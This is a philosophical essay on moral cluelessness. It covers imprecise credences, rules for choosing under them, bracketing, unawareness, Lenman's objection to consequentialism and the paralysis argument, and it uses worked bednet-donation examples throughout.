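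Even if we knew whether the population would grow or shrink, we would still have to decide whether the change was good. More people put more strain on resources and wildlife, but historically larger populations have also produced more inventions, perhaps just because they contained more inventors. Some philosophers think it is good in itself for there to be more people with lives worth living. Greaves also cites Emily Clough's worry that when foreigners pay for clinics, governments have less incentive to provide health care and citizens have less reason to demand it.

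Together, these effects could easily matter more than the child's 60 years. Greaves says that many people attracted to effective altruism give nothing for this reason, or much less than they otherwise would, in case the money is wasted or does harm.

### Why the reasons do not cancel

The argument from mirror stories worked because swapping the two acts left an equally plausible story, but here it doesn't. The mirror image of "saving this child will add to a population that is running out of water" is "letting this child die will add to a population that is running out of water", which is much harder to believe. The arguments that do oppose the worry about water, such as the one about inventors, are of a different kind and have their own evidence and weaknesses.

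Greaves says that no remotely plausible principle requires equal credence in a claim and its denial whenever the arguments are inconclusive, even if having good arguments on both sides makes the situation symmetric in a looser sense. If one did, a juror who had heard some evidence for each side would always have to think the defendant was as likely as not to be guilty.

Slightly improving one option also shows that this isn't an ordinary tie. If you are choosing between two identical boxes, one of which contains a prize, and somebody tapes a pound coin to the left one, you should take the left one. But suppose you can't decide whether bednets do more good than harm in the long run, and the charity starts giving away a toothbrush with each net. The donation is now slightly better, but you are probably just as undecided. If you had thought that donating and not donating had exactly the same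 expected value, the toothbrush should have been enough to make you donate.

### A range of credences

Greaves explores the idea that in such cases a rational person has imprecise credences. Her beliefs are represented by a set of probability functions, called her representor, instead of a single function. When the evidence doesn't favour any of several functions over the others, she keeps them all.

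For example, suppose that a donation gives a child 60 extra years of good life, and that its indirect effects are worth either 200 more such years or 200 fewer. Keeping the money is worth 0. If p is the donor's credence that the indirect effects are negative, the expected value of donating is

60 + 200 × (1 − p) − 200 × p = 260 − 400p.

If the evidence about population, inventions and politics allows any p from 0.3 to 0.7, the expected value can be anything from +140 to −20.

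| Credence that the indirect effects are negative | Expected value of donating |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | +140 |
| 0.4 | +100 |
| 0.5 | +60 |
| 0.6 | +20 |
| 0.65 | 0 |
| 0.7 | −20 |

Donating is better than keeping the money if p is below 0.65 and worse if p is above it. Her range for p includes values on both sides of 0.65, so donating is better under some probability functions in her representor and worse under others. This is how Greaves describes cluelessness on this model.

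The donor has no more reason to weight every value of p in the range equally than to weight them in some other way. Taking the middle of the range, which gives an expected value of +60, assumes equal weights, so it does not justify donating.

Imprecise credences don't always leave people clueless. If the indirect effects were worth only 100 years either way, the expected value would run from +100 to +20, and donating would be better at every credence in the range. The donor is clueless only because the indirect effects are large compared with the direct benefit and the range of credences is wide enough to include 0.65.

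### Three rules for choosing

Someone who has a range of expected values can't use expected value to decide what to do, so Greaves considers three rules that could replace it.

The liberal rule permits an act unless some alternative has a higher expected value on *every* function in the representor. Keeping the money is better than donating when p is above 0.65 and worse when p is below it. Neither act is better on every function, so the rule permits both. Greaves objects that this makes the donor's situation too much like that of Buridan's ass, which starved between two equally good piles of hay because it couldn't choose. Most of us would pick a pile without any discomfort, so the liberal rule doesn't explain why the donor feels so uneasy.

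The restrictive rule permits an act only if no alternative has a higher expected value on *any* function. Keeping the money is better at 0.7 and donating is better at 0.3, so the rule forbids both. This makes the choice an odd moral dilemma, because every option in the usual dilemmas involves something abhorrent, such as killing, but neither giving to a malaria charity nor keeping one's money is abhorrent. Greaves adds that if both acts are wrong and there is nothing more to say, the donor may as well pick one, again as we would with the piles of hay.

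The supervaluational rule borrows an idea from theories of vague words. An act is determinately permissible if no alternative is better on any function, and determinately impermissible if some alternative is better on every function. Otherwise it is indeterminate whether the act is permissible. (Greaves writes "all" in the first condition, but her discussion requires "any".) On this rule it is indeterminate whether the donor may donate and whether she may keep the money, so no fact about which act is permissible can guide her choice.

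Greaves thinks this rule comes closest to explaining the discomfort, because two acts that are indeterminately permissible don't share a moral status the way two permitted acts do. But she mentions an argument by Williams that knowing an act is indeterminately permissible isn't enough to produce the discomfort. The rule also seems to imply that we would be equally uncomfortable about many choices that hardly trouble us.

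### Everyday choices

Conditions CC1 to CC3 hold for a government deciding whether to go to war, and also for someone deciding which degree to take, whether to have children or whether to give up caffeine. There are good arguments on each side and no standard way of weighing them. According to Greaves, most people accept that they have to decide such things somewhat arbitrarily, and we would think something was wrong with a person who was paralysed by every inconclusive argument.

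She concludes that either the worry about charity is also a kind of pathology, or the three conditions don't identify what causes it. A possible explanation is that donating is an optional sacrifice whose whole purpose is to do good. Someone who takes the wrong job still gets a salary, but someone who gives to a charity that does more harm than good has lost her money for nothing. If this is right, the discomfort is partly about giving something up, and a theory of credences won't fully explain it.

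### Settling on one credence

Greaves imagines a sceptic who says that a rational donor settles on a credence. If she settles on 0.5, donating has an expected value of +60 and she should donate. On this view her predicament is an ordinary decision under uncertainty, and there is nothing further to explain.

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that perfectly rational people always have precise credences. His argument uses a pair of bets, which Mogensen describes. Suppose your credence that it will rain tomorrow runs from 0.3 to 0.7. Bet A wins you $15 if it stays dry and loses you $10 if it rains. Bet B, which you will be offered immediately afterwards, wins you $15 if it rains and loses you $10 if it stays dry. If you accept both, you gain $5 whatever the weather.

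The expected value of each bet runs from −$2.50 to +$7.50, so the liberal rule permits you to refuse each one. You could therefore refuse both and miss out on a certain $5. This can't happen to someone who has a single credence and maximises expected value, because she would refuse A only if her credence in rain was at least 0.6, and B only if it was at most 0.4.

Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga assumes too much about rationality, and that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions. One way to do this would be to evaluate the bets together. Accepting both is worth exactly $5 on every probability function, so the liberal rule forbids a plan of refusing both. The drawback is that someone who has refused A must then accept B because of a bet she can no longer take. She could have refused B if nobody had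 offered her A.

Even if Elga is right, his argument doesn't determine which credence the donor should have. Two people with the same evidence could settle on 0.64 and 0.66, in which case the first should donate and the second should not, as Greaves's sceptic accepts.

Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, keeps precise credences but tries to explain what is special about these cases. He thinks our best guess is fragile, meaning that further thought or evidence could easily change it, and that we have reasonable prospects of improving it. In the example, a donor with a credence of 0.5 that the indirect effects are positive expects +60 from donating. If she could first learn whether they were positive, she would donate only if they were, gaining 260, and otherwise keep her money, so she would expect 130. The information is worth 70, more than the 60 she expects from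 donating without it. Lewis therefore suggests studying how population affects technological progress instead of refining estimates of how many children the nets save, even though the first question is harder.

The main argument for imprecise credences is that any single number would be arbitrary. Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, replies that imprecise credences face the same problem. Here, nothing obviously makes the top of the range 0.7 rather than 0.64, but with 0.64 donating would be better on every probability function. Carr proposes that we should instead be uncertain about what to believe, which she considers a kind of precise view. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* raises the related objection that there is no sharp boundary between plausible and implausible probability functions, so verdicts that depend on the most extreme ones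 are arbitrary.

Both views therefore have a cutoff that their proponents can't justify. But if credences are precise, 0.64 and 0.66 lead to opposite obligations, while under the liberal rule, crossing the cutoff only changes donating from obligatory to optional.

### Bednets and Batkid

In 2013, San Francisco spent about $105,000 letting Miles Scott, a boy who had just finished treatment for leukaemia, be the superhero Batkid for a day. Donors later covered the cost. The Make-A-Wish Foundation arranges experiences like this for critically ill children, at an average cost of about $7,500. The philosopher Peter Singer thinks it is clearly better to spend such sums on bednets, because saving a life is better than making a wish come true.

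Mogensen argues in *Maximal cluelessness* that someone who cares only about doing the most good doesn't have to prefer the bednets. She doesn't have to prefer the wishes either. The argument has three parts:

1. Almost all of the difference in expected value between the two donations comes from their long-term effects.
2. Our evidence about these effects is so poor that a reasonable representor will include at least one probability function on which Make-A-Wish does more good.
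3. An act is permissible unless some alternative is better on every function. Mogensen calls this the maximality rule, and it is the same as Greaves's liberal rule.

To support the first two parts, he cites Nick Bostrom's estimate that reducing the risk of human extinction by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. On that estimate, a donation that saves one child does more harm than good in expectation if it also raises the risk by more than one chance in ten quadrillion. Nobody can say whether more bednets would raise or lower the risk by that much.

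Mogensen expects the same result for GiveWell's other top charities. He is also sceptical about projects that aim to improve the distant future directly, because we can't observe whether they work.

Mogensen admits that he can't prove the second part, because nobody has a satisfactory theory of how wide our range of credences should be. He discusses James Joyce's counterexample to the view that the range should cover every chance the evidence leaves open. You draw a coin from an urn in which every coin biased towards heads is matched by one equally biased towards tails. Your coin could have any bias, but your credence that it will land heads should be exactly one half. Ignorance alone therefore doesn't make a credence imprecise if the possibilities are symmetric, as they are here and in the mirror stories. Mogensen has to rely on the intuition that the possible effects of bednets aren't symmetric.

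The maximality rule is also very permissive. Suppose our donor considers giving half the money, which has half the expected value of giving it all, minus 1 for the trouble of splitting it. Giving everything is better if p is low and giving nothing is better if p is high, so giving half is not best at any value of p. But neither alternative is better than giving half across the whole range of p, so the rule permits the hedging that Greaves describes.

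A stricter rule would permit an act only if it was best on at least one function. Mogensen points out that this might forbid giving to Make-A-Wish once there are more options. For example, if bednets do harm by increasing the population, funding family planning should do more good than granting wishes, provided we can find a family-planning programme that works. He also considers judging each act by its lowest expected value. Under this rule, our donor should keep her money, because −20 is worse than 0. Mogensen thinks rationality can't require such pessimism.

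He claims only that we can't rule out the maximality rule. He is inclined to believe that effective altruists are right about which charities are best, but doesn't know how to defend this without understating our uncertainty.

### Bracketing

Most people would react to all this by ignoring what they can't work out and giving to the charity that saves lives. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) turns this reaction into a rule. Its example has three beneficiaries. Bednets would save one child, which is worth 10 to that child, and Make-A-Wish would grant another child a wish, which is worth 1. The third beneficiary is future generations, who get −100 if resources run out and 50 if they don't. The credence that resources will run out is 0.3 if the money goes to Make-A-Wish, and anything from 0.3 to 0.8 if it goes to bednets.

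Make-A-Wish then has an expected value of 1 − 30 + 35 = 6, while the bednets' ranges from −60 to +15, so it is indeterminate which is better overall. The indeterminacy comes entirely from effects on future generations. If we set those aside, bednets are better by 10 to 1.

The simplest version of the rule, which Kollin and colleagues call bottom-up bracketing, leaves out every individual for whom we are clueless about which act is better, and adds up the effects on the rest. This rule can recommend an act that is certain to do less good. Suppose we have no idea whether it will rain, so our credence in rain runs from 0 to 1. Act A gives Ann 1, and gives 10 to Bob if it rains or to Carl if it doesn't. Act B gives Ann nothing, and gives 20 to Carl if it rains or to Bob if it doesn't. B does more good in total whether or not it rains, by 20 to 11. But we are clueless about which act is better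 for Bob and for Carl, so the rule leaves both out and recommends A because it is better for Ann.

Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer top-down bracketing, which looks for the largest groups of people for whom we can tell which act is better. If the same act is better for all of these groups, the rule recommends it. Otherwise, the rule gives no verdict. In the weather example the largest such group is everybody, so the rule recommends B. In the bednet example it is the two children, so the rule recommends the bednets.

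But top-down bracketing can still rank acts in a circle. Suppose there are now three acts, they affect only Ann and Bob, and we still know nothing about the weather.

| | Ann | Bob, if it rains | Bob, if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| B | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 20 |

C beats A because its total is higher in either weather. In each of the other two comparisons, which option has the higher total depends on the weather, so we set Bob aside and go by Ann, who does better from A than from B and better from B than from C. So A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

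Someone with circular rankings seems open to exploitation. Suppose she has A, and we offer to swap it for a slightly worse version of A. If she refuses, we offer B, and if she refuses that, we offer C. She knows she would accept C at the end, so she would accept B before that, because she prefers B to C. Her first choice is therefore between the worse version of A and B. She prefers the worse version of A, so she accepts it, although she could have kept A.

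Kollin and colleagues avoid this by applying the rule to whole plans. They first rule out any plan that is worse than another available plan on every probability function, and use bracketing only to choose among the rest. C is certainly better than either version of A, which leaves B and C, and bracketing chooses B. The drawback is that she ends up with B when she could have had the slightly worse version of A, which bracketing ranks above B if we compare only those two. Kollin and colleagues accept this but doubt that their solution is the best one, partly because it may not always recommend gathering information about the effects we have set aside.

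The rule also depends on how we divide up the beneficiaries. Suppose the indirect effects in our original example, worth 200 or −200, consist of a sure loss of 70 this century followed by either a gain of 270 or a further loss of 130 in later centuries. If we treat the future as one beneficiary, we set it aside and donate for the sake of the child's 60 years. If we treat this century and later centuries separately, bottom-up bracketing sets aside only the later ones and implies that we should not donate, because 60 − 70 = −10. Top-down bracketing gives no verdict, because the child and the later centuries together favour donating, while the child and this century together oppose it. Kollin and colleagues suggest dividing the future finely into regions of space and time, which also avoids having to compare people who exist after only one of the acts. But it is not obvious which division is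 best, just as it was not obvious which list of colours to use with the Principle of Indifference.

The philosopher Brian Hedden objects to principles of this kind. He argues that when we can't tell which option is better for somebody, her interests aren't exactly balanced, so a reason from elsewhere needn't settle the choice. Kollin and colleagues reply that this begs the question, because bracketing is the proposal that such a person gives us no reason either way. Their main argument for bracketing is that it gives the intuitive answer in cases like the bednets. This is probably enough to make it worth considering, but not to show that we may ignore large effects simply because we don't understand them.

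Di Giovanni (2025), in *Resolving radical cluelessness with metanormative bracketing*, extends the idea to uncertainty about which normative view is correct. Someone might think it quite likely that no act is better than any other, but also take seriously views that favor some acts over others. If she averages over all these views, the first makes the result indeterminate. He proposes a choice rule, adapted from bracketing, that avoids this.

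### Effects nobody has thought of

Some important possibilities may never have occurred to the donor, a problem philosophers call unawareness. In 1900, nobody deciding whether a larger population would be good could have considered nuclear weapons or antibiotics, and we are presumably missing things of the same importance. Kollin, Di Giovanni and colleagues argue that knowing we are unaware of many possibilities should make our credences about the distant future very imprecise. One way to represent those possibilities is to add a "catchall" to the list for everything we haven't thought of. But there is no principled way to decide how probable the catchall is, or how good or bad its contents would be.

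Suppose our donor gives the catchall a probability of 0.1 and thinks that under it donating could be worth anything from −1,000 to +1,000. Her expected value then runs from 0.9 × (−20) − 100 = −118 to 0.9 × 140 + 100 = +226, instead of from −20 to +140. The range is more than twice as wide. She would be clueless even if she were certain that the known indirect effects were worth +20.

*Brief notes on key limitations in Mogensen's Maximal cluelessness* objects that Mogensen understates our uncertainty by leaving out considerations like these, which makes it easier for sceptics to say that our credences should be more precise. In its strongest form, the argument from unawareness is supposed to show that someone who cares impartially about everyone has no justification for preferring any act to any other. A forum post with the same title as Elga's paper, *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*,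 resists this conclusion by denying that rational credences can be imprecise.

Another way to resist it is to treat the catchall as simple cluelessness. If we know nothing about an effect, we have no more reason to expect it from donating than from keeping the money, so perhaps it cancels in expectation. This has some force, because the arguments that made the bednet case complex were ones we had thought of. But it assumes that nothing we are unaware of depends on the systematic differences between the acts. Saving a child differs from not saving one in ways that are likely to matter, and a consideration nobody has thought of could be as one-sided as the familiar ones.

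### Checking side effects one at a time

Friederich thinks complex cluelessness is less of an obstacle to helping people in the near future than Greaves fears. If a side effect is systematic, it should occur in most places where a charity works, so researchers can look for it. Effects that aren't systematic, such as a bednet saving a child who becomes a brutal military leader, depend on so many coincidences that they count as simple cluelessness.

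In November 2021, GiveWell published an analysis of four ways in which bednets might do harm:

- Mosquitoes could become resistant to the insecticide.
- Free nets could distort the local market for nets.
- Communities could receive unequal treatment.
- The programme could take skilled workers away from more urgent jobs.

It concluded that none of these was likely to outweigh the benefits. Friederich notes that GiveWell's later report had no such section.

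These checks are useful, but they cover effects that appear within a few years, and none concerns population. On population, Friederich relies on the historical record. William Vogt in 1948 and Paul Ehrlich in 1968 feared that growing populations would bring ecological collapse. Since then, life expectancy has risen, extreme poverty and child mortality have fallen, and the predicted catastrophes haven't happened, partly because farming has improved. A donor can study the arguments on each side and give according to her own considered view.

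This doesn't have to produce a precise credence to be useful. If the record brought the top of our donor's range down from 0.7 to 0.6, the lowest expected value of donating would rise from −20 to +20, and she would no longer be clueless. But the record can't show what we haven't thought of, or whether bednets slightly change the probability of extinction, the effect Mogensen's argument depends on.

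In a 2020 talk, Greaves suggested instead choosing projects, such as those that reduce the risk of extinction, for their expected long-term effects from the start. Friederich doubts that this avoids complex cluelessness. Cutting stocks of nuclear weapons, for example, might make war more likely by making a first strike more attractive. Research into cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight might weaken efforts to reduce emissions, and even a small trial to find out could have that effect.

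## Whether ignorance of outcomes counts against consequentialism

Suppose the donor reads everything written about bednets and still can't tell whether they do more good than harm in the long run. She then can't use consequentialism to decide what to do with her money. Lenman thought this kind of ignorance shows that consequentialism is false, but that conclusion needs a separate argument.

### Two routes from ignorance to falsehood

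Notes on Lenman's paper from MIT OpenCourseWare reconstruct one route as follows:

1. According to consequentialism, the right act is the one with the best actual consequences.
2. Most of our important acts have huge effects that nobody can trace.
3. So if consequentialism is true, we can hardly ever tell whether we have acted rightly.
4. Starting the Holocaust changed who was born on an enormous scale, so if consequentialism is true, we can hardly tell whether Hitler acted wrongly.
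5. We can easily tell that he acted wrongly.
6. So consequentialism is false.

Nobody wants to deny the fifth step. A consequentialist who judges acts by their expected consequences can deny the first, because Hitler had no reason to expect any benefit that could make up for the murder of millions. On this view he acted wrongly whatever happens over the next ten thousand years. Consequentialists who judge acts by their actual consequences can say that Hitler was wicked and that nobody should ever act as he did, but they can't say they know his act was wrong in their sense.

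The other route relies on the easily missed premise that an adequate moral theory must be able to guide action, which Chappell spells out in *The Cluelessness Objection*. Without that premise, our ignorance would prove very little, because there can be a fact of the matter that nobody knows, such as how many fish were in the Atlantic on the day Columbus sailed.

Defenders of the premise can appeal to the principle that we ought to do only what we can do. A beginner playing the world chess champion is physically able to make the winning moves, but she doesn't know which they are, so it would be silly to tell her that she ought to win. It may be equally silly to tell people to bring about the best possible future. But some moves would still win, even if she can't find them. The example therefore supports the premise more as a claim about good advice than as a claim about which moves are best.

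### Standards and procedures

Consequentialists traditionally reply to worries about guidance that their theory states what makes acts right and doesn't require people to decide by working out consequences. A tennis coach can believe that the right shot is whichever one wins the point and still tell players to think only about the ball. A consequentialist could likewise advise us to keep promises, help people in front of us or maximise expected value, on the grounds that people who do these things bring about better results.

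Lenman answers that the same problem arises for procedures. According to the notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, he argues that a consequentialist can recommend a procedure only because using it would actually produce the best results. To know that, she would need to know the results of people using it, for all time, and using it changes who is born just as any other act does. Nobody can compare how the future goes under each procedure the way the coach can compare how many points the players win.

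The notes offer two replies. First, being largely clueless is different from being wholly clueless, since a reason we know about doesn't get weaker because there may be others we don't know about. Second, expected consequences may be what makes an act right, and not just a means to the best actual ones, because this fits better with what morality is about. For example, it is hard to believe that Alice acted wrongly when she bought the runaway a ticket for the bus that crashed.

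Chappell also questions Lenman's demand for a further justification of expected value. If we could identify an alternative that would do better on average over enough similar choices, that alternative would have the higher expected value, and we should already be choosing it. So if Lenman's critique worked, it would show that saving a life doesn't have positive expected value, not that expected value is a bad guide.

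These replies work well for the old lady, where the unforeseen effects cancel in expectation. They don't help the donor if her evidence doesn't support any particular expected value. The theory would then give no verdict in her case even if rightness depended on expected consequences.

*Option Ranges*, by a different Chappell, argues that we are ignorant of our options as well as their outcomes. Between any two acts open to somebody at a given moment there are others, so the options are indefinitely many and nobody can pick out the best one. According to this argument, the command to do the best act fails both as a procedure and as a standard, since nobody can check whether an act meets it. But this again assumes that somebody must be able to apply a standard. Anyone who thinks a game can have a best move that no player will ever find will reject that assumption.

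### The comparison with scepticism

Dorsey thinks a comparison with metaphysical realism puts anyone who rejects consequentialism because of cluelessness in an awkward position. Metaphysical realists believe that the world exists independently of what we think about it, and few of them give this up because a sceptic argues that they might be dreaming.

The argument "If realism is true, I don't know that I have hands; I do know that I have hands; so realism is false" does have the same form as the argument about Hitler, and hardly anybody accepts the one about hands.

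Most realists, however, would say that we do know we have hands, and that the sceptic is asking for more certainty than knowledge requires. Consequentialists who judge by actual consequences can't likewise claim to know that saving a drowning child is right, because the odds that the rescue turns out better than leaving the child are only about even. To keep their theory, they would have to be like a realist who accepts that we don't know we have hands.

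This position is coherent, but realism isn't meant to guide action. A critic who thinks moral theories must do so can therefore consistently treat consequentialism differently from realism. The comparison works best against people who think ignorance alone refutes a theory.

### Patterns of action

In *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014), Burch-Brown uses statistical theory to argue that consequentialists may have good reason to think a pattern of action tends to have better consequences, even if they can't trace the consequences of any one act. Similarly, a casino can't predict a single spin of the roulette wheel, but it can be confident of making a profit over a year. She recommends choosing strategies on this basis. A strategy can be a rule, a character trait or a way of going about things, and it need not be conscious. People who are affectionate to their friends aren't usually trying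 to improve the world, but a consequentialist can still recommend affection. Mill had already replied to Whewell that the effects of rules are easier to predict than those of detailed individual policies.

The random walk gives some support to this. If 3.2 trillion future people each make an independent difference of one life, the unforeseen effects of a single rescue typically come to about 1.8 million lives, as before, and far outweigh the life saved. Suppose instead that a general practice of rescuing people saves four million lives over a century. The practice also changes who is born, but one rescue would eventually have changed practically everybody, so further rescues add little to the unforeseen difference. It is still about 1.8 million lives, and the practice turns out better than having no practice about 99 per cent of the time.

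So we could be confident that the practice was good while having no idea whether any particular rescue was. This is a strange result for anyone who thinks consequentialism is about single acts. It also doesn't help much with an individual's choices, because someone who rescues three people in a lifetime falls far short of rescuing four million.

Burch-Brown acknowledges that the law of large numbers, which she relies on, applies only to events that we can sensibly treat as having an underlying probability distribution. Philosophers disagree about which events those are. She mentions a proposal that complex systems behave in simple ways when the small influences on an outcome are numerous and independent, or when the connections between them tend to cancel out, as with dice and the climate. She says it is difficult to specify exactly when this happens.

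The indirect effects of the donor's gifts probably don't cancel out over many donations. If bednets change the size of the population, and the change is bad, it is bad every time. In the earlier example, a donation gives a child 60 years of life and has indirect effects worth 200 years more or 200 years fewer. If the direction is the same for every donation, a million donations are worth either 260 million years or minus 140 million. Repetition makes it more certain that the total will be large, but we still don't know whether it will be positive.

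### When a great deal is at stake

Lenman asks us to imagine choosing between two beaches for the D-Day landings. One is probably much better than the other, but we have no military reason to prefer either. The only difference we know about is that landing at the first will break a dog's leg. Lenman thinks the dog gives us at best an extremely weak reason to choose the second beach, and that foreseeable benefits usually give us similarly weak reasons.

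Cowen suspects that this intuition depends on what he calls the Principle of Roughness, that a small improvement to one of two roughly equal options needn't make it the better one. But a large improvement can make it better. If we can't say whether Beethoven or Mozart was the better composer, discovering fifty more Beethoven symphonies as good as his Fifth would probably settle the matter. Cowen therefore replaces the dog with a hundred innocent civilians, which makes it obvious that we should land at the other beach.

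He concludes that cluelessness is at most a reason to care less about small benefits and more about very large ones, such as preventing nuclear war or curing a million children of smallpox. He calls this "big event consequentialism". He also thinks that Lenman's example is unusual because we know nothing about what matters most. Suppose the first beach would be better in a windstorm, and the chance of a windstorm is one in a thousand. If landing at the better beach saves 100,000 lives, the first beach is better by 100 lives in expectation. We should choose it, although we would be almost as ignorant as before.

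Cowen concedes too much about the dog. If there is no reason to prefer either beach, this is an ordinary tie, like the choice between two identical boxes, and the effect on the dog should break it. Roughness better describes the bednets case, where the toothbrush made no difference.

A large enough benefit can settle cases of this second kind. The expected value of the donation ran from −20 to +140, so if the child gained more than 80 years instead of 60, donating would be better at every credence in the range. Burch-Brown objects to Cowen that larger acts will tend to have larger hidden consequences too. If the donor buys twice as many nets, the range becomes −40 to +280, which still includes negative values. The objection seems right about systematic effects such as population growth, but it is much less of a problem for the effects of changed births, which level off once every future person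 is different.

Downgrading small benefits is also a problem, because many small benefits can add up to a large one. Cowen agrees that lifting a billion people out of poverty one at a time is worth as much as doing it all at once. He replies that somebody who faces a single choice isn't choosing for the whole billion, and that some great goods outweigh any number of small ones, as a civilisation outweighs any number of dogs' legs. The first reply is worrying because, if a billion people each had the chance to lift one person out of poverty and each treated it as a small event, they might leave all billion poor.

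One of Cowen's other arguments doesn't fit well with big event consequentialism. He says that if the long run really is incalculable, even a small chance that the world will end soon should decide the matter, because we can compare the options only in that case. This reasoning supports helping an old lady across the road as clearly as it supports stopping a nuclear bomber.

### What matters and what we can find out

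Chappell rejects the premise about guidance. Suppose the fate of the world depends on whether you pull a lever left or right, and you can't find out which will save it. It would be strange to conclude that the fate of the world doesn't matter. Chappell thinks you should blame your circumstances, not the moral theory, which is right about what is at stake.

This rests on the view that we should settle what matters before asking whether we can find out how to promote it. Utilitarianism combines the claim that everybody's well-being is what matters with the claim that we have reason to do whatever promotes what matters. To refute it, a critic has to undermine one of these claims. Our ignorance of how to promote people's well-being undermines neither, since what matters doesn't depend on whether we can find out how to achieve it. Inferring what matters from what we can find out looks like wishful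 thinking, as if a patient concluded that her disease must be harmless because no test could detect it.

This seems to me the best reply to Lenman, but it allows that the true moral theory might be useless to everyone who ever lives. Chappell is less pessimistic, because he thinks saving a life has positive expected value until someone shows otherwise. Others who care about doing the most good are less sure, and in August 2026 the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) invited responses to a series of posts by Anthony DiGiovanni on whether impartial altruists have any guidance.

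Lenman could also retreat to a narrower claim. The lever case shows that the *goodness* of a future can depend on things we can't know, but it is less clear that the *rightness* of an act can. If you pull the lever to the left and the world ends, most of us would say you were unlucky, not that you did something wrong. So consequentialism might be correct about which futures are better but mistaken about what we ought to do. A consequentialist can avoid this objection by defining rightness in terms of expected value, but only when the expected values can be compared.

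### Accepting ignorance, and closed scenarios

Slater explores two replies that he thinks philosophers have neglected. The first, which is close to Chappell's, is that consequentialists can accept that we don't know the moral status of most acts and deny that this makes their theory any less true. The second is that the objection doesn't apply to closed scenarios, such as the last two people on Earth sharing their food.

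Philosophers' thought experiments often leave out long-run effects. In a standard objection to consequentialism, a surgeon can kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five others, and critics say that consequentialism wrongly tells the surgeon to do it. To say this, they must treat the hospital as closed, assuming that the five survivors won't change the next thousand years for the worse. If we could never know what consequentialism recommends, we could never know that it recommends the wrong thing. So a critic who argues from cluelessness has to be careful about also using the surgeon case.

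Slater thinks that any dissatisfaction with these two replies may tell us something about what we demand from a moral theory. The obvious demand is for guidance in the world we live in. His claim that closed scenarios help is also conditional on their being possible. We can stipulate that an act has no further effects, but that may require laws of nature very different from ours.

Accepting ignorance of outcomes also assumes that there are facts about them to know. If Hájek is right that there is usually no fact about what would have happened had we acted differently, a consequentialist who compares actual outcomes with those that would have happened must say that hardly any act is determinately better than another. He calls this "a huge bullet to bite", since donating to Oxfam is obviously better than going on a killing spree. This is much worse than not knowing which act is better, and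 Slater's first reply doesn't address it.

### Whether other theories do better

If every moral theory has this problem, it can't be a reason to prefer one of them. Theories that also recognise duties such as keeping promises have less of an advantage here than they seem to. Suppose the donor has promised to lend the money to her brother, and the promise counts for 50 on the same scale as the years of life. The net value of donating then ranges from −70 to +90, so she is still clueless. The promise would settle the matter only if it counted for more than 140, or if she set aside the indirect effects because she couldn't assess them. But a consequentialist who set them aside could also reach a verdict, based on the 60 years that the child would gain. Theories with such duties therefore have an advantage only when there are no foreseeable consequences to go by.

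Lenman thinks non-consequentialists have a principled reason to set such effects aside. He favours broadly Kantian or Aristotelian theories that focus on people's characters and the quality of their wills. As *The Cluelessness Objection* reports, he accepts that unforeseeable consequences very plausibly matter, but says they needn't be of moral concern any more than earthquakes and meteor strikes are. Chappell replies that a good person obviously does care about earthquakes, and would prefer fewer future genocides. Lenman's view is more plausible if he means only that we shouldn't judge people's characters by effects they couldn't have foreseen. But consequentialists can agree with that, so it isn't a reason to reject their theory.

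Rule consequentialists hold that an act is wrong if the best set of rules forbids it, where the best rules are those whose general adoption would have the best consequences. Judging acts by rules may not let them benefit from the predictability of patterns. *A puzzle for rule consequentialists (and others)* argues that if the theory is true, its supporters can't defend it as they usually do, by showing that it ties our particular moral convictions together. Cluelessness suggests one reason why this defense might fail. To check that the theory agrees with our conviction that torture is wrong, we would need to know that the best rules forbid torture, which requires knowing what would happen over the whole of history if people adopted them. A rule that a whole society adopts changes who is born even faster than a single act does.

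Someone who follows an absolute rule, which applies whatever the consequences, doesn't have to compare futures. But most people don't want to follow such a rule when millions of lives are at stake, and a rule against causing harm is difficult to follow if nearly every act eventually causes somebody's death.

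## The paralysis argument against rules that forbid causing harm

Most people who reject consequentialism think that killing somebody is worse than letting somebody die. MacAskill and Mogensen argue that anyone who believes this and accepts that ordinary acts have enormous unforeseen effects should do as little as possible for the rest of their life. The nearest precedent they find is the Jain ideal of *sallekhana*, sitting motionless until you starve so that you harm no living thing. They think their argument's conclusion is absurd, and that one of the beliefs that lead to it must be given up.

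The donor could not get an answer about the bednets from consequentialism. Non-consequentialists face a different problem, because the paralysis argument implies a definite answer that hardly anybody could live by.

### Weighing harms more heavily than benefits

Driving to the supermarket delays other people and so changes who is born, which leads to some deaths and prevents others. MacAskill and Mogensen think that the fatal road accidents alone may eventually number in the thousands or even millions, both for those the drive causes and for those it prevents. We have no reason to expect the drive to cause more of them than it prevents.

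How much these deaths count depends on three moral claims. One is the doctrine of doing and allowing, which holds that the reason against doing harm is stronger than the reason against allowing an equal harm. Shelly Kagan pointed out that this doctrine alone doesn't capture what most people believe. In a case of Philippa Foot's, you are driving to a beach to save five people from the tide, and the only path is so narrow that you would have to run over somebody walking on it. Most people think you must not drive on. But driving on would also do good, by saving the five, so the difference between doing and allowing can't by itself explain the verdict. We also need a harm-benefit asymmetry, on which the reason against harming someone is stronger than the reason to give someone an equal benefit.

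The remaining claim is that benefits you produce yourself don't get the same extra weight as harms you cause yourself. MacAskill and Mogensen defend it with a case in which you have the only vial of a drug. You can use it to save one person, or let someone else use it to save five people whom you can't reach. Obviously you should let the five be saved. But if the benefits you produce yourself got that much extra weight, you would have to save the one.

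Suppose a death you cause counts as −2, a death you allow counts as −1, and a life you save or allow to continue counts as +1. If you drive, k people will die who would otherwise have lived, and k people will live who would otherwise have died.

| | If you drive | If you stay at home |
|---|---|---|
| The k people who die only if you drive | −2k (you cause their deaths) | +k (you allow them to live) |
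| The k people who die only if you stay | +k (you save them) | −k (you allow them to die) |
| Total | −k | 0 |

If k is 1,000, the drive scores −1,000, and the milk you wanted to buy can't make up for that. The same number of people die in both futures, so the whole difference in score comes from who counts as having caused the deaths.

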